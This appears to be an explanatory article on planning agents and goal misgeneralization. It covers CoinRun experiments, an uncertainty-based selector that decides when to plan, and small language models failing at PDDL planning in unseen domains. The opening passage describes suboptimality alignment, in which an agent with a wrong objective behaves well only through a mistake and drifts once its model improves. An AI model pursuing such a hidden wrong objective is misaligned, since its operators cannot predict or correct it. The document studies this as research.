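Hubinger and colleagues describe a related case called suboptimality alignment, in which an agent with a wrong objective behaves well because of a mistake. In their example, a cleaning robot's objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans the room because its world model wrongly predicts that cleaning destroys dirt. If the model improves, the robot stops cleaning and looks for something that serves its objective better, even if an operator upgraded the model expecting the robot to do the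 same job more accurately.

These are arguments and thought experiments. To test them, experimenters would have to train a planner and a matching model-free agent on CoinRun with the coin at the end of each level, then test both with the coin elsewhere, giving the planner several search budgets. They would count how often each agent reaches the coin, reaches the end without it, or dies on the way. If search reduced deaths but not missed coins, the planner would be a more capable agent with the same wrong aim. The test levels would also need something harmful that only a skilled agent could reach, since missing a coin only lowers the score.

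### Tests that could separate the explanations

An operator can learn more from several tests that need few resources than from a single score in a new environment. One test is to run the same trained agent in the new situation with different search budgets, such as 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 simulations per decision. If the agent chooses the same actions each time, the search isn't determining them, and the policy prior alone should predict its behaviour just as well. If the actions change, a forecast made at one budget may not apply at another, and an operator who increases the budget after testing is in effect deploying an untested agent.

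With a search budget of zero, the agent acts from its policy prior. Comparing its actions with the full agent's in each state shows where search changes the action. Those states deserve most of the observer's attention because they are where the model and the value function affect what the agent does. Average scores can hide these differences, since the two versions can score the same while disagreeing in many states. For a network such as DRC, which has no search to switch off, the nearest equivalent is to vary the number of computation steps it takes before acting.

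A third test changes one local fact, such as the reward at one exit or a wall in one passage, and lets the agent observe only that change. An agent that uses its model to revise its decisions should change course in distant states that the new fact affects, and nowhere else. A policy that has only learned responses to what it sees shouldn't change until it gets new experience in those states. The experimenter has to make sure that the agent has registered the change, because a failure to adapt could come from the replay buffer rather than the lack of a planner.

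None of these tests directly measures whether knowing the mechanism improves forecasts. A direct test would compare predictions written down in advance by observers who know the agent's model, objective and search settings with those of observers who know only its past behaviour. Chung and colleagues' set-up could automate this if they trained the predictor on four-box Sokoban levels and tested it on seven-box levels.

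### Learning when to plan

An operator can also measure how uncertain a reactive policy is. Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, built an agent that uses this uncertainty to decide whether to plan or react. The reactive part is an ensemble of four networks that learned by copying a planner's actions. For tasks with a fixed set of actions, the agent averages the four networks' action probabilities and computes the entropy of the result:

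$$u(s)=-\sum_{j}\bar P(j)\log \bar P(j)$$

If all four networks assign 100% probability to the same action, u is 0. If two assign 100% to left and two assign 100% to right, the average is 50% for each action and u is 0.69.

A second policy, the selector, receives this uncertainty, the distance to the goal, its own last choice, and a short history of all three. It can take one reactive step or call a planner with a short, medium or long horizon. Executing an action takes one unit of time, and each planning step adds half a unit. The selector was trained by reinforcement learning to reach the goal as quickly as possible.

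Labiosa and Hanna tested it in five environments, with 20 tasks in most experiments. The reactive networks had trained on half of the tasks. The table shows the average time to finish, including planning time, so lower numbers are better.

| Environment | Selector | Always react | Best fixed planning horizon | Selector's reactive choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 | 44% |
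| DoorKey | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 | 24% |
| Fetch | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 | 77% |
| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 51% |
| Navigation | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 | 20% |

The selector beat every fixed strategy in all five environments, although its lead over the best fixed horizon was small in DoorKey and Navigation. The selector stopped planning when the reactive networks had trained on all the tasks. Removing the uncertainty score raised the average time over the five environments from 24.1 to 36.8, mostly because of Box Push, a simplified form of Sokoban. Removing the history raised the average even more, to 43.5, so the selector also relied on signs that the agent had stopped making progress.

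The planner had a perfect model of each environment, so planning was always safe and its only drawback was the time it took. A learned model may be least accurate in the same situations where the reactive policy is most uncertain. Labiosa and Hanna cite earlier work by Young and colleagues in which world models generalized more robustly than reactive policies, but the failures in *AnyGoal* show that an operator can't assume they will. A selector for a learned planner would also need an estimate of the model's uncertainty. In addition, the tasks were unfamiliar only to the reactive networks, since the selector was apparently trained on all of them.

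Uncertainty of this kind can help predict whether an agent will act competently, but not which goal it will pursue. In CoinRun, four networks that had all learned to run right would still agree when the coin moved, and u would stay low. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) studies a similar remedy in CoinRun, where the agent can ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations. This can work only if the agent detects something unfamiliar about the moved coin. The ACE agent in the 2023 *CoinRun* experiment instead kept learning in the new levels without receiving rewards there. It went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

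### Language models in new planning domains

The same questions arise for language models that write plans. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-3-1.7B, a small language model, on 40,000 planning problems from ten domains, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. Each problem was written in PDDL, a formal language, and gave the model the goal and the complete rules, including which actions exist, what each one requires and what it changes. The model learned to reproduce plans found by Probe, a conventional planning program, and another program, VAL, checked whether each new plan was valid.

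On 1,000 new problems from the ten training domains, 82.9% of the model's plans were valid. On 500 problems from two other domains, Rover and Briefcase, none were valid. If the true success rate had been even 1%, the probability of 500 straight failures would have been less than 1%. Probe had solved all 500, because the researchers kept only problems for which they had a valid plan. Unlike this model, a program that searches using the written rules can thus handle a new domain as easily as an old one.

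Belcamino and colleagues tried three changes to the training. They replaced every meaningful name with an arbitrary symbol, so that "move" might become "a_0" in one problem and something else in the next. They also removed timestamps and brackets from the plans. Each of these two changes caused a large drop in performance in familiar domains, although the problems and solutions were logically the same. The third change was to reward the model for plans that VAL accepted, which brought it to its plateau of about 80% in half the training time. Success in the two new domains stayed at zero under all three changes.

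The researchers conclude that the model relies heavily on domain-specific patterns, and they limit this conclusion to their own configuration. They used a small model, trained each version once, and tested it on only two unseen domains, so the result is a poor guide to what much larger models can do. The model also had to write out its entire plan at once, whereas an agent that acts one step at a time can notice that an action has failed and try another.

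These percentages don't show how the model produces its plans. The 82.9% could come from memorized templates, or from an internal procedure that works through the rules but depends on familiar names. The model may have failed in new domains because it didn't understand the new rules, or because it understood them but couldn't find a plan. VAL reports whether a plan has unreadable syntax, breaks a rule or stops short of the goal, so a breakdown of the 500 failures by type would help separate these explanations.

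High scores in new environments are just as ambiguous. A language-model agent usually runs inside other software that may store notes, retry failed actions or search over alternatives, and the score measures the whole system. If the score rises, the language model may have become better at planning, its training may have included more tasks like the ones in the test, or the surrounding software may be doing the planning.

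The tests for smaller agents have counterparts here. Labiosa and Hanna compare reacting to answering at once, and planning to reasoning step by step. An experimenter can limit the length of the reasoning like a search budget, or ask for the first action with no reasoning, which is close to running the policy prior alone. The simplest test for a model that reads PDDL is to change one rule in a familiar domain, for instance so that a truck has to refuel before every trip. A model that works from the rules should add the refuelling stops, while one that reproduces a familiar template will leave them out.
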